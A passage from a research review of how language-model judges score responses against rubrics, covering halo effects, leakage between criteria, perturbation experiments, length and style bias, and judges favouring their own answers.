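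Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence of judges exceeding trained raters, and calls the question unresolved until someone preregisters a same-instrument comparison. One reason is that the result is sensitive to calibration. The other is that the check was commissioned only after the first result was known, and Sunkavalli acknowledges that a clean failure of the hypothesis might not have prompted one. The audit therefore supports the narrower claim that language-model judges differ widely in how strongly their errors on different criteria correlate. A fairer test would also need a calibration that does not depend on which group of raters is larger.

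### Profiles within a single essay

Another approach is to set overall quality aside and test whether a judge can identify a particular writer's strengths and weaknesses. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, tried this on 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners. Eighty trained raters had scored each essay overall and on ten aspects, including accuracy, fluency and logicality. The researchers kept the 12 raters whose scores fitted a Rasch model acceptably on every aspect, and used their scores, adjusted for rater severity, as the reference.

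They first show that ordinary validation is inadequate for this purpose. In the reference scores, overall proficiency correlated highly with the individual aspects. When they asked language models for only an overall score, that score also correlated strongly with the human scores for individual aspects. A judge that ignored the criteria and reported its general impression ten times could therefore appear to judge all ten aspects well.

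Their alternative compares each aspect score with the same learner's average. Suppose human raters give a learner an average of 6 across the ten aspects, with 4 for accuracy and 7 for fluency. A judge that gives 6 for every aspect gets the learner's general level right but misses the weakness in accuracy and the strength in fluency. If it gives every learner their average in this way, its accuracy scores will still correlate well with the human ones. Subtracting the average removes any halo that raises or lowers all of an essay's scores equally, so the judge is assessed only on the differences between aspects.

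On this test the three models, GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, tended to do better than a single human rater at finding relative weaknesses on several aspects, while human raters were better at finding relative strengths. The models scored each aspect in a separate call. At least under those conditions, their scores carried some information about individual criteria, so judges do not always report just one general impression.

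The human reference scores have a halo problem too, because raters were instructed to give the overall score before the aspect scores. If the overall score pulled the aspect scores towards it, the human profiles are flatter than the real ones, and some genuine weaknesses will not appear in the reference. Bannò and colleagues adjusted for severity on each aspect separately, which cannot correct an influence that affects several aspects together.

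### Verdicts that follow the wording of the criterion

Patterns in a judge's scores may also come from the rubric. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text of a criterion is enough to predict the verdict. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, judge four other models' responses against criteria that clinicians had written for HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. They then trained a classifier on the criteria and verdicts, without showing it the conversations or responses.

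The classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on yes and no verdicts) of 80 to 88 percent, compared with 50 percent for always guessing the most common verdict. Plain accuracy is not very informative here, because that guess would have been right 76 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model and the version of the benchmark. Criteria that the judge failed tended to be longer and to contain words such as "not" and "fail". Classifiers also beat chance on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of research questions outside medicine.

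A perfect judge could also produce this result. Small models will usually fail a hard criterion, such as one that requires the correct starting dose of a particular drug, so the classifier may only have learned which criteria are difficult. Bagaria and colleagues recognise this possibility and do not claim that the wording causes the verdicts.

Criterion wording can explain correlated scores only when different responses are scored on different criteria. SummEval and the essay audit used the same criteria for every response. If a criterion's wording leads a judge to say no, it does so for every response, and a constant cannot create a correlation across responses. In the Rasch model, this effect would be part of criterion difficulty. HealthBench, however, has different criteria for each conversation. One clinician may write ten demanding criteria full of prohibitions, and another ten easy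 ones. If a study pooled their verdicts, passes would cluster in some conversations and fails in others, which could look like a halo effect even if the judge had considered every criterion separately.

To control for difficulty, Bagaria and colleagues changed one thing at a time. They had another model write two responses for each of about 500 criteria, one that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge gave the right verdict on both responses in 37.7 percent of the 493 valid pairs. It gave both responses the same verdict in 44.4 percent of pairs, and in 17.8 percent it passed the response that violated the criterion and failed the one that met it.

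They also kept the response and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected for 16.8 percent of responses from Gemma and 32.2 percent of those from Llama, and most of the unchanged verdicts were "no" both times. Some of these may be correct, since a response that mentions no dose, for example, fails both "gives the right dose" and "gives a wrong dose". This objection applies less to the test with rewritten responses, although that test depends on a 7-billion-parameter model having written them as intended. Errors on that scale from a judge this small are little evidence about stronger judges, but they show that a verdict can be largely insensitive to the quality named in its criterion.

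## Experiments that damage one quality of a response

Nisbett and Wilson varied their instructor's manner, kept his accent and looks the same, and checked which ratings changed. A perturbation test applies this method to a response. The experimenter damages one quality in a copy of a high-scoring response, has the judge score both versions on every criterion, and compares the scores. The scores for the damaged quality and for any broader criterion that includes it should fall, and the others should stay the same.

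Suppose someone corrects the seasons answer so that it describes July as hot in Paris and cold in Sydney. A careful marker now answers the four criteria yes, yes, yes, no. Putting the error back should change only criterion 3, from yes to no. Criterion 1 asks only whether the answer names the tilt. If the judge also changes criterion 1 from yes to no, and does so consistently over repeated runs, the Sydney error caused the change, because nothing else differs between the two versions.

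If an edit leaves the correct verdict on a criterion unchanged, any average change in the judge's verdict must be a change in the judge's error. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to estimate the real correlation between the qualities. Damaging fluency and accuracy in separate experiments also shows the direction of the influence. The causal claim depends on the edit leaving the correct verdict unchanged, a condition that *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) builds into its definition of "distracted evaluation", in which a rating changes after someone adds a feature that doesn't affect the stated criterion.

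### Eleven criteria and eighteen edits

Hu and colleagues ran a large test of this kind after comparing correlations on SummEval. They arranged 11 common criteria in a tree, with overall quality at the top. Below it are readability, which covers the writing, and adequacy, which covers how well the text matches a source. Readability includes fluency, coherence and simplicity, and fluency includes grammaticality. Adequacy includes informativeness and faithfulness. Faithfulness includes non-contradiction (nothing in the text conflicts with the source) and non-hallucination (the text adds nothing that can't be confirmed from the source).

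They then designed 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at one of seven criteria. One of their texts summarises a chat in which Josh wants to buy a tablet and Brian tells him other brands are better than Apple. The spelling edit turns "wants" into "wantts" and "know" into "kno". The conflicting-fact edit has Brian recommend Apple and warn against Samsung. Another edit swaps the first and last sentences.

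There were 1,000 original texts: summaries of news and conversations, paraphrases, and descriptions of tables. Simple rules produced four kinds of edit, and GPT-4 wrote the other 14 from handwritten examples. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (on a fifth of the texts) and Prometheus. Each wrote a short analysis before giving a rating from 1 to 5, and Hu and colleagues averaged ten ratings per score. For each pair of edit and criterion, they calculated the average drop:

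Drop = average over texts of (score of the original − score of the edited text)

Hu and colleagues also needed to know which drops in score were legitimate. Forty annotators compared originals with edited versions, one criterion at a time, and chose the better version or called them equal. When the annotators had the most detailed definitions of the criteria, their most common answer matched the tree for 94.4 percent of the 198 pairs of edit and criterion. The researchers based the test on these matching pairs.

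### How far the damage spread

These are some of the drops in GPT-3.5's scores:

| Edit | Drop on the target | Drops on criteria that should not have moved |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Grammaticality 3.65 | Simplicity 1.30, non-contradiction 1.22, coherence 1.16 |
| Conflicting fact | Non-contradiction 3.68 | Coherence 2.91, grammaticality 2.78, simplicity 2.54 |
| Unsupported details | Non-hallucination 2.17 | Non-contradiction 1.18, simplicity 1.10, informativeness 0.23 |
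| Uncommon phrases | Simplicity 0.80 | Grammaticality 0.17, non-contradiction 0.07 |
| Swapped sentences | Coherence 0.15 | Grammaticality 0.17, non-hallucination 0.16 |

Misspelling words in summaries lowered their average score for non-contradiction by more than one point, although the summaries conflicted with their sources no more than before. Introducing conflicting facts lowered the average grammar score by nearly three points. These drops are too large to be due to chance, because a score on a five-point scale can change by at most four points, so the standard error of the average change over 1,000 texts cannot exceed 0.13.

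Adding a conflicting fact did proportionally more damage to the untargeted criterion than adding spelling mistakes did. After a conflicting fact, grammaticality dropped 76 percent as much as non-contradiction, the target. After spelling mistakes, which targeted grammaticality, non-contradiction dropped 33 percent as much. The 76 percent figure may be somewhat too high, because the originals scored around 5 and a drop of 3.68 left non-contradiction close to the bottom of the scale, with little room to fall further.

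Of the three causal models of halo, the general impression model fits these results poorly, because unsupported details lowered non-hallucination by more than two points but hardly affected informativeness. The effects of contradictions and language errors spread much more widely, as the salient dimension model would predict. Poor discrimination between criteria may also contribute, because spelling mistakes affected simplicity and coherence, which also concern the writing, more than adequacy, which fell by 0.76. However, spelling mistakes also lowered non-contradiction by 1.22, which does not fit that pattern.

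Swapping or deleting sentences barely changed any score. GPT-3.5 seems not to have detected this damage at all. These edits therefore give no information about leakage, because a perturbation test is informative only when the score for the targeted quality falls.

Hu and colleagues used isolated judging. Each prompt to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contained a description of the task, one criterion, the source and the text to rate. Leakage therefore occurs even when criteria are judged separately, and it must have come from the response itself, through its content or its surface features. Telling the judge to rely only on the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently.

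GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should have fallen, but worse at keeping the others steady, especially after grammatical errors and contradictions. Both results could arise because GPT-4 reacts more strongly to damage in general. When an edit negated a statement, for instance, its rating of overall quality fell by 1.93, while GPT-3.5's fell by 0.31. A judge that reacts more strongly will lower unrelated scores more, even if the same proportion of the damage spreads to them. GPT-4's larger errors on unrelated criteria therefore don't establish that it separates criteria less well. Prometheus did worst on both parts of the test and hardly distinguished the criteria.

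### Ratings without a criterion

To find out where the unwanted drops in score came from, Hu and colleagues removed some or all of the criterion from the prompt. In some prompts they kept only its name or only its definition. In others they replaced it with the word "Aspect" or left the space empty. The scores still reacted to grammatical errors and contradictions in much the same way.

Lowering a score for bad spelling is reasonable when the prompt doesn't specify what to rate, so the empty-criterion result is not an error in itself. It matters because the models reacted the same way when the prompt specified an unrelated criterion. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models have a default way of evaluating text, which adds to the criterion's effect. Bagaria and colleagues' judge changed its verdict at a low rate when the criterion was reversed, which is compatible with such a default.

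In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) offer a possible mechanism. They examined two small judges, Themis and a later version of Prometheus, as they rated intact and damaged news summaries. They copied each judge's internal activity from the intact run into the damaged run, one location at a time, and measured how much of the original rating returned. Early processing depended on the kind of error. A swapped name or number mainly affected activity at the altered words, while a wrong preposition also affected activity at the words after it. Later, information about all eight kinds of error passed through largely the same middle layers to the end of the prompt, and the rating formed at the same late layer.

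If information about different errors merges in this way, a judge could lose track of which error matters for which criterion. Vasava and Jiang did not test for this leakage, because they asked for a single rating and kept only the pairs in which the damage had changed that rating.

### Edits that damage more than their target

The main objection to perturbation tests is that an edit meant to damage one quality may damage several. Even the Sydney error may do this. Criterion 2 covers how the tilt changes the sunlight a hemisphere receives, and a pupil who thinks July is hot in Sydney may not understand that the hemispheres have opposite seasons. A strict marker could reasonably change criterion 2 from yes to no, and a judge that did the same would then be correct rather than showing leakage.

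The same doubt applies to some of the drops in Hu and colleagues' results. Unsupported details make sentences longer, so part of the 1.10 drop in simplicity may be justified. A conflicting fact may not fit the rest of the text, which would justify some of the drop in coherence. The annotators thought that contradictions damaged non-hallucination, although the tree predicted no effect.

The annotators' check resolves only part of the objection. Their 23,040 judgments covered edited versions of just four source texts, one from each dataset. The judgments are good evidence about the kinds of edit but weak evidence about the other 996 texts, where GPT-4 may have changed more than it should have. Taking the most common answer also hides slight damage that only a minority noticed. The annotators saw both versions side by side, so their answers help establish what the edit damaged, but not how large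 a halo effect people would show when rating one text alone.

The objection is weakest for the effect of conflicting facts on grammar scores, because "Apple is the best brand" is as grammatical as the statement it replaced. A text that starts at 5 can lose at most four points, so grammatical damage could explain the average drop of 2.78 only if about 70 percent of the edited texts had serious grammatical errors. Hu and colleagues inspected a sample of the edits and would probably have noticed so many. By the same calculation, spelling errors would have to make about 30 percent of the texts flatly contradict their sources, which is hard to believe of edits like "wantts".

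Future tests could reduce the problem by checking each edit. *MAWILE* (2026) describes a toolkit for this kind of experiment, which specifies where each type of edit applies, how it should affect the verdict and how to validate it.

### Trainee teachers and unedited texts

Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues, in *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, review several experiments with human raters in which researchers prepared a good and a poor version of the same text. In one by Jansen and colleagues (2021), spelling influenced ratings on five other criteria, including grammar and support for arguments. Such experiments show what caused the change in ratings, but they usually involve only a few altered texts, which may not represent what pupils write.

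Trüb and colleagues therefore used unaltered texts. They asked 200 trainee primary-school teachers in an English-teaching course to rate stories by sixth-grade learners of English. Each trainee rated four of 34 stories on nine criteria. Trüb and colleagues treated existing ratings by two experienced, intensively trained experts as the stories' actual quality. They then predicted the trainees' ratings on each criterion from the experts' ratings on all nine. Ideally, only the experts' rating on the same criterion would predict the trainees' rating.

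Vocabulary and spelling each influenced the trainees' ratings on seven of the other eight criteria, most clearly grammatical correctness. Holding the other expert ratings constant, trainees rated a story's grammar 0.27 standard deviations higher when its spelling was one standard deviation better, and 0.24 higher when its vocabulary was. The same difference in the experts' grammar rating went with an increase of only 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. The simple correlation between the trainees' and the experts' grammar ratings was 0.50, so the trainees looked fairly accurate until the analysis took the other qualities into account.

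This analysis provides stronger evidence than correlating a rater's scores with one another, because the expert ratings give a separate estimate of each real quality, but it is weaker causal evidence than an experiment. If the experts measured grammar imperfectly, the estimated effect of spelling could include some of the effect of good grammar, because the two tend to go together. The trainees also gave each story an overall rating before they saw the nine criteria, which may have encouraged a halo effect.

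### Tests on newer models

Hu and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from late 2023, and no later study in this report repeats all their combinations of edits and criteria. The closest follow-ups differ in task and design, and generally found less leakage.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg et al., 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including the halo effect. Each bias had 1,000 tests, and each test presented two versions of a management decision that differed only in the element meant to trigger the bias. The model answered each version in a separate call, and a formula converted the difference between its answers into a score from −1 to 1. The paper reports evidence of every bias in at least some of the models. This suggests that halo effects in language models also occur outside rating text, but management decisions are too different from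 rubric scoring to show how large the effect is in a judge.

A study by some of the same researchers as the 2024 experiment comes closer to rubric scoring. In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o review 508 papers accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In each review, it scored contribution, soundness and presentation from 1 to 4 and gave an overall rating from 1 to 10. GPT-4o also edited the papers to exaggerate their novelty, remove details of their methods, or add typing errors and disorganised passages.

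None of the three criterion scores changed by more than 0.03 points on average. The only statistically significant change among these was a drop in the presentation score after methodological details were removed, which left the soundness score unchanged. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model having treated a flaw in soundness as a flaw in presentation. But the average drop rounds to zero and totals less than three points across the 508 papers. Their definition of presentation also includes whether it is clear "what was done and why", and missing methods make that less clear. Because the soundness score did not change when soundness was damaged, the result is little evidence that GPT-4o separates the criteria well.

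Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit preserves the quality in question and change it when a small edit alters that quality. They set the judges' thresholds so that each scored at least 0.90 on the first requirement. The judges then scored 0.945 on it and only 0.319 on the second. A judge can therefore look resistant to leakage because it is insensitive to small changes in general.

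The best evidence of improvement comes from a scoring system that uses GPT-5-series models. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested it on 545 short answers about workplace and study situations, which the system scores for skills such as collaboration. Spelling is irrelevant to these skills. They altered random characters at rates from 5 to 50 percent and scored the answers again:

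| Characters altered | Mean score (1–5) | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | 0 |
| 5% | 3.06 | −0.05 |
| 20% | 3.08 | −0.03 |
| 30% | 2.98 | −0.13 |
| 40% | 2.24 | −0.87 |
| 50% | 1.70 | −1.41 |

In Hu and colleagues' example about Josh, spelling errors affect only about 2 percent of the characters, yet edits of that kind lowered GPT-3.5's non-contradiction score by 1.22 points. The score from Walsh and Ivan's system fell by a tenth as much when 30 percent of the characters were wrong. The score's steep fall from 40 percent onwards is probably not leakage, because the text is then close to random letters and a reader can no longer find the collaboration in it.

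Newer models are only one possible reason for this resistance. The system's language models extract features chosen for the skills being scored, and a regression trained on human ratings turns them into a score. Either step could filter out the effect of spelling. The system also gives one score per answer, so the experiment could not show whether damage to one skill would lower the score for another. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that developed the system, so an independent test would carry more weight. Their result still shows that severe spelling errors need not affect a score for something other than spelling.

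### Overall scores that the parts predict

Some judges also give an overall score. If it closely matches the criterion scores, the judge may seem to have assessed the parts and then combined them. Bhat and Varma, in *What makes the whole?*, tested whether judges do this on summaries, dialogues and essays, with four models, three prompts and four datasets. The criterion scores accounted for 75.5 to 93.4 percent of the variance in the overall scores.

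A halo effect can produce the same result. Suppose a judge doesn't assess any of the criteria. Instead, it forms an overall impression, reports it as the overall score, and gives four criterion scores that each equal this impression plus independent noise. If the noise in each score has the same variance as the impression, averaging the four scores cuts the noise variance to a quarter of the impression variance. The average then predicts the overall score with an *R*² (the share of variance explained) of 1/1.25, or 0.80, which is within Bhat and Varma's range.

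They also compared how models and people rank the criteria by importance to the overall score. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for opposite ones, ranged from −0.07 to 0.20. If there were no ties, models and people agreed on which of two criteria mattered more in about 47 to 60 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. Some of this disagreement may be a statistical artefact. When criterion scores are strongly correlated, it is hard to tell which of them influenced the overall score, so the inferred orderings can be unstable.

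Damaging one quality of a response is a more direct test of whether a judge builds its overall score from the criteria. If it does, the damage should lower the score for that criterion and, through it, the overall score. Bhat and Varma report that predictable overall scores did not guarantee this sensitivity, though their abstract gives no effect sizes. The structure of the rubric explained 38.4 percent of the variance in how the models' criterion scores related to their overall scores, compared with 2.2 percent for the choice of model. As with the school writing test in Western Australia, a pattern that looks like a trait of the rater may come more from the rubric.

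## Experiments and audits on length, style and authorship

An experiment that damages grammar or accuracy changes something that at least one criterion covers, but rubrics often have no criterion for length, tone or authorship. In that case, no verdict should depend on these features. Researchers first studied the problem in judges that choose the better of two whole answers. Lin (2026) recounts in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* that those judges rewarded length until evaluators explicitly controlled for it.

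A judge's preference for longer answers is weak evidence of how it scores any single criterion, because the longer answer may be better overall. To test a single criterion, an experimenter can pad or restyle a response while keeping its content fixed. An auditor can instead check whether length predicts the judge's verdict among unaltered responses that people gave the same verdict. To test the effect of authorship, an experimenter can show the judge the same text under different names, or compare the judge's errors on its own responses with its errors on other models' responses.

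### When padding changes a factuality score

Suppose a developer scores factuality as the percentage of an answer's claims that are correct. The seasons answer makes six claims: the tilt causes the seasons, the tilt is about 23.5 degrees, the northern half leans towards the Sun in June, that half then gets steeper sunlight and longer days, July is hot in Paris, and July is hot in Sydney. All but the last are true, so the correct score is 83.

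The developer then writes two longer versions. The padded one adds phrases such as "Let's take this step by step", which claim nothing about the world. The extended one adds four true facts about the Earth's orbit and the solstices. The judge's scores below are invented:

| Version | True claims | Correct score | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 of 6 | 83 | 83 |
| Padded | 5 of 6 | 83 | 89 |
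| Extended | 9 of 10 | 90 | 94 |

The padded answer gained six points through leakage. The extended answer gained 11, seven of which reflected real improvement. Without the padded version and a count of the claims, the developer could wrongly attribute all 11 points to length bias or to real improvement.

The wording of the criterion determines which additions count as content. Under the yes/no criterion "contains no factual error", adding the four true facts should not change the verdict, because the false claim about Sydney is still there. Under "explains how the tilt changes the sunlight", one added sentence could correctly change the verdict from no to yes. The experimenter therefore has to work out the correct verdict for every criterion after every edit.

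Padding can also raise a score by hiding an error, so that the judge misses it even if it has no preference for long answers. This is also leakage, but it needs a different remedy. Padding some error-free answers that the judge sometimes fails by mistake would help separate the two causes. A preference for length should raise the pass rate of these answers, but hiding errors can't, because they have no errors to hide.

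### Restyled research ideas

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 research ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and used DeepSeek-V3 to produce variants, for a total of 15 versions per idea. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by adding a grand narrative, more confident claims or more emphasis on novelty. Others changed the substance by removing support, adding a logical flaw or supplying more information. The judges scored each version on several dimensions.

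Their Style Bias Index is the average, over ideas and dimensions, of

|(restyled score − plain score) − (paraphrase score − plain score)|

The plain score cancels, which leaves the absolute gap between the restyled version and a neutral paraphrase. The index was 0.566 for judges without correction for style. But the average absolute gap is above zero even for a judge that ignores style, because scores vary at random. If each score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ*, the expected gap is 2*σ*/√π, or about 1.13*σ*. A standard deviation of half a point would produce an index of 0.564. Comparing two neutral paraphrases in the same way would show how much of the reported figure is noise. The absolute value also doesn't show whether a style raised or lowered the scores.

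The judges gave the idea with stronger substance the higher score in only 50.4 percent of pairs. The figure was 55.4 percent when the weaker idea had persuasive packaging and the stronger one was plain. Ties count as failures, so neither figure can be compared directly with chance. The two sets contain different pairs, but if style were overriding substance, the second figure would probably be lower than the first. The judges' main weakness in this test seems to have been that they often missed differences in substance, whether or not the wording was persuasive.

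The "verbose" variant may also change more than presentation, because it adds detail to the description and a judge could reasonably treat that detail as content.

### Accuracy ratings for short answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested how length affects judgments on a named criterion. GPT-4 wrote answers of about 100 and about 50 words to 40 general questions, with various kinds of planted error, and the researchers checked and edited them. GPT-4 then compared the answers in pairs, in both orders, for accuracy, helpfulness and language, once with a separate prompt for each quality and once with a single prompt for all three.

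These are the Elo ratings for accuracy alone:

| Type of answer | Separate prompts: long | Separate prompts: short | One prompt: long | One prompt: short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1200 | 1158 | 1284 | 1146 |
| One minor factual error | 1120 | 1016 | 1221 | 1045 |
| Several minor factual errors | 993 | 857 | 1054 | 895 |
| Several major factual errors | 794 | 746 | 805 | 730 |
| Spelling errors only | 1139 | 1051 | 1178 | 969 |
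| Grammatical errors only | 1018 | 908 | 911 | 761 |

The short version had the lower accuracy rating in every row. With separate prompts, the average gap was 88 points, equivalent to the longer version winning about 62 percent of comparisons if ties count as half a win. With a single prompt for all three qualities, the average gap was 151 points, or about 70 percent. Wu and Aji suggest that the qualities influence one another when the model judges them together, even though the prompt asks for independent judgments.

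Not all of this gap is leakage. GPT-4 wrote the short answers from scratch, so the long and short versions differ in content as well as length, and three errors in 50 words are more concentrated than three in 100. The definition of accuracy also includes logical consistency, which a fuller answer may show better. The cleanest comparison is between the correct answers, which have no planted errors. Their gap with separate prompts was 42 points, equivalent to winning 56 percent of comparisons.

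Asking about accuracy separately still helped. When GPT-4 gave only an overall preference, it rated long answers with several minor errors at 1206 and short correct answers at 1096. When asked separately about accuracy, it rated the flawed answers at 993 and the correct ones at 1158. So a specific criterion can reduce the influence of length without removing it.

### How judges weigh style and correctness

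In *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), judges on Arena-Hard-Auto gave an overall preference and a separate preference on each of five criteria. Across models, the overall score correlated with style at 0.999, completeness at 0.963, correctness at 0.881, safety at 0.727 and conciseness at 0.114, averaged over four judges. Feuer used the same five criteria again in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025).

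As in the 2025 study, correlations across whole models don't show that good style raised the correctness verdicts. The low figure for conciseness counts against the simplest kind of halo, in which one favourable impression raises every score.

The researchers also altered the responses of the top-scoring model and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again:

| Change to the responses | Loss in overall score |
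|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

GPT-4o-mini also did the rewriting, under instructions to keep every factual claim, while the researchers chose and inserted the factual errors themselves. The judge penalised tone and brevity far more than a factual error. These priorities are questionable, but they aren't necessarily leakage, because style was one of the criteria and the losses are in the overall score. To test for leakage into a single criterion, one would have to check whether the correctness verdict fell when only the tone changed.

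### Length in answers that nobody altered

An audit of unaltered responses usually fits an equation such as

judge's verdict = *a* + *b* × human verdict + *c* × length + error

If *c* is above zero, longer responses receive better verdicts than shorter ones that people judged the same. This result depends on the accuracy of the human labels. Suppose 80 of 100 long answers and 40 of 100 short answers truly meet a criterion, and the human labels are wrong one time in ten. People will pass 74 long answers, of which 72 meet the criterion, and 42 short answers, of which 36 do. Among the answers people passed, a perfect judge would pass 97 percent of the long ones and 86 percent of the short ones, so the audit would report a length bias that doesn't exist.

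If human raters also favour length, controlling for their verdicts creates the opposite problem, because it removes part of the judge's bias along with the real differences. This is a realistic worry, since the expert annotators in Wu and Aji's study rated short correct answers 140 points below long correct ones on accuracy, while GPT-4 rated them 42 points below. However, the experts judged only a small sample of the pairs.

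Lin shows that a raw correlation with length can be misleading. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations and then graded all the answers three times. On any one question, longer answers tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge.

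The pattern did not hold across writers. Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230, yet their average scores were almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. Luna's average score ranged from 0.790 to 0.934 depending on reasoning effort, while the length of its answers hardly changed. Lin concludes that the judges rewarded completeness. Answers that cover more of the required points are usually longer, but a writer does not score higher just for being wordier.

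This reading is plausible, but the design can't confirm it because length and authorship vary together. The near-equal averages would also result if Sonnet's answers were slightly worse and a length bias made up the difference. No human examiner graded the answers, so there is no independent measure of their quality. The analysis uses scores for whole questions, and 18 of the 24 questions had at most one criterion. The analysis therefore provides some evidence against a large length bias but very little about leakage between criteria.

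### Judges grading their own answers

A judge can favour its own responses even when no author is named, because the text may resemble what the judge would write. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with 12 models that acted as both writers and judges. The main experiments used isolated judging with yes/no criteria.

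A program could supply the correct verdicts for two benchmarks, IFEval and LiveCodeBench. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The researchers used 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and turned each of 5,685 unit tests into a criterion. A unit test checks whether a program gives the right output for a particular input.

They measured how often a judge wrongly passed a criterion that a response had failed. The ratio in the last column divides the rate for the judge's own responses by the average rate for models from other families:

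| Judge | Benchmark | Own failures passed | Others' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | IFEval | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.47 |
| Qwen 3 235B | IFEval | 80.0% | 61.7% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | IFEval | 35.9% | 36.6% | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| Qwen 3 235B | LiveCodeBench | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |

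The paper's summary says that judges can be "more than 50% more likely" to pass a failed criterion on their own output. That figure compares two error rates and doesn't mean judges wrongly pass half of their own failures. The evidence from IFEval is also weaker than the ratios suggest. GPT-5 had only 32 failures of its own on that benchmark and passed seven of them, so its ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.48 to 2.53. Only two of the 12 judges had IFEval ratios clearly above 1.

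On LiveCodeBench the effect was much larger for some judges. GPT-5's verdicts there were 97 percent accurate overall, but it passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs had failed. A judge can therefore be accurate on average and still judge one author's work badly.

GPT-5's ratio may be high because GPT-5 writes better programs, whose mistakes are harder to find. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared responses that the 12 judges had found similarly hard to assess. The ratio fell, but it stayed between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups. In a second check, they used only tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failure as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely to pass its own as Qwen 3 235B's.

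These checks do not rule out a shared blind spot. If a model wrongly treats July as a hot month in Sydney, it will make that error when answering and miss it when judging, even if it cannot recognise its own text. By this report's definition, missing the error is an ordinary mistake about the criterion, not leakage from authorship.

The researchers found some evidence that recognition is a cause. They asked nine open-weight judges whether each response was their own. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own responses that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. But the recognised programs may also differ in other ways. A stronger test would be to rewrite a faulty program in another model's style, without fixing the fault, and check whether the verdict changed.

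### Self-preference without a correct answer

Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, where no program can check the criteria, so they took the majority verdict of five large judges from different families as the reference. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, 10.9 points too high. Llama 4 Maverick's score for itself was almost unbiased, and its ratio of 0.71 means it was less likely to pass its own failures than other models'.

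The HealthBench results only partly support the expectation that vague criteria leave more room for self-preference. The researchers estimated how each kind of criterion changed the odds that a judge scoring its own response would wrongly decide in its favour. Self-preference was stronger under some themes, including communication and emergency referrals. But when they grouped criteria by the quality being assessed, those on communication quality showed no more self-preference than those on accuracy. Negative criteria, which describe something a response should avoid, increased the odds of a wrong favourable verdict by about 8 percent.

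### Why the exam graders looked unbiased

Lin found no sign that judges favored answers from their own model family. Luna's judges gave Luna's answers an average of 0.874 and Sonnet's 0.886, while Sonnet's judges gave Luna's answers 0.861 and Sonnet's 0.864. If anything, each family slightly favored the other's answers after accounting for their general quality.

The results most likely differ from those of the other studies because most of the exam questions came with an official answer. Lin tested how much the official answer mattered on 12 questions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer barely changed agreement between judges, at 0.888 compared with 0.880 on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. Removing the official answer as well reduced agreement to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. The scores still separated good answers from bad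 on a mathematics question that judges could solve themselves, but did so much less well on questions where a judge needed the official answer.

A judge given the correct answer has less need to rely on fluency, length or familiarity. It is also partly protected from its own blind spots, because the prompt would state, for example, that July is cold in Sydney. The *GIM* guidelines offer the same advantage by telling experts to write the correct value into the criterion. Lin does not report whether length or family bias appeared when the official answers were removed, so this explanation remains untested. A direct test would be to pad the same exam answers and grade them with and without the official answer.

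An objective criterion does not prevent self-preference by itself; the judge must also be able to check it with the information it has. Whether a program passes a unit test is a matter of fact, but a judge that cannot run the program has to infer the result from the code. That may be why GPT-5's self-preference was so large on LiveCodeBench, but small and uncertain on the simpler instructions of IFEval.

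The scoring format probably explains some of the disagreement too. Wu and Aji and the 2024 study by Feuer and colleagues used pairwise comparison, while the exam judges scored one answer at a time. A judge that very slightly prefers the longer of two equally accurate answers may choose it every time in pairwise comparison, but can pass both when scoring yes/no criteria. Pombal and colleagues compared the formats on IFEval and found significantly more self-preference in pairwise comparison than when judges checked the criteria for one response. Within rubric scoring, judging the criteria separately produced slightly more self-preference than judging them together.

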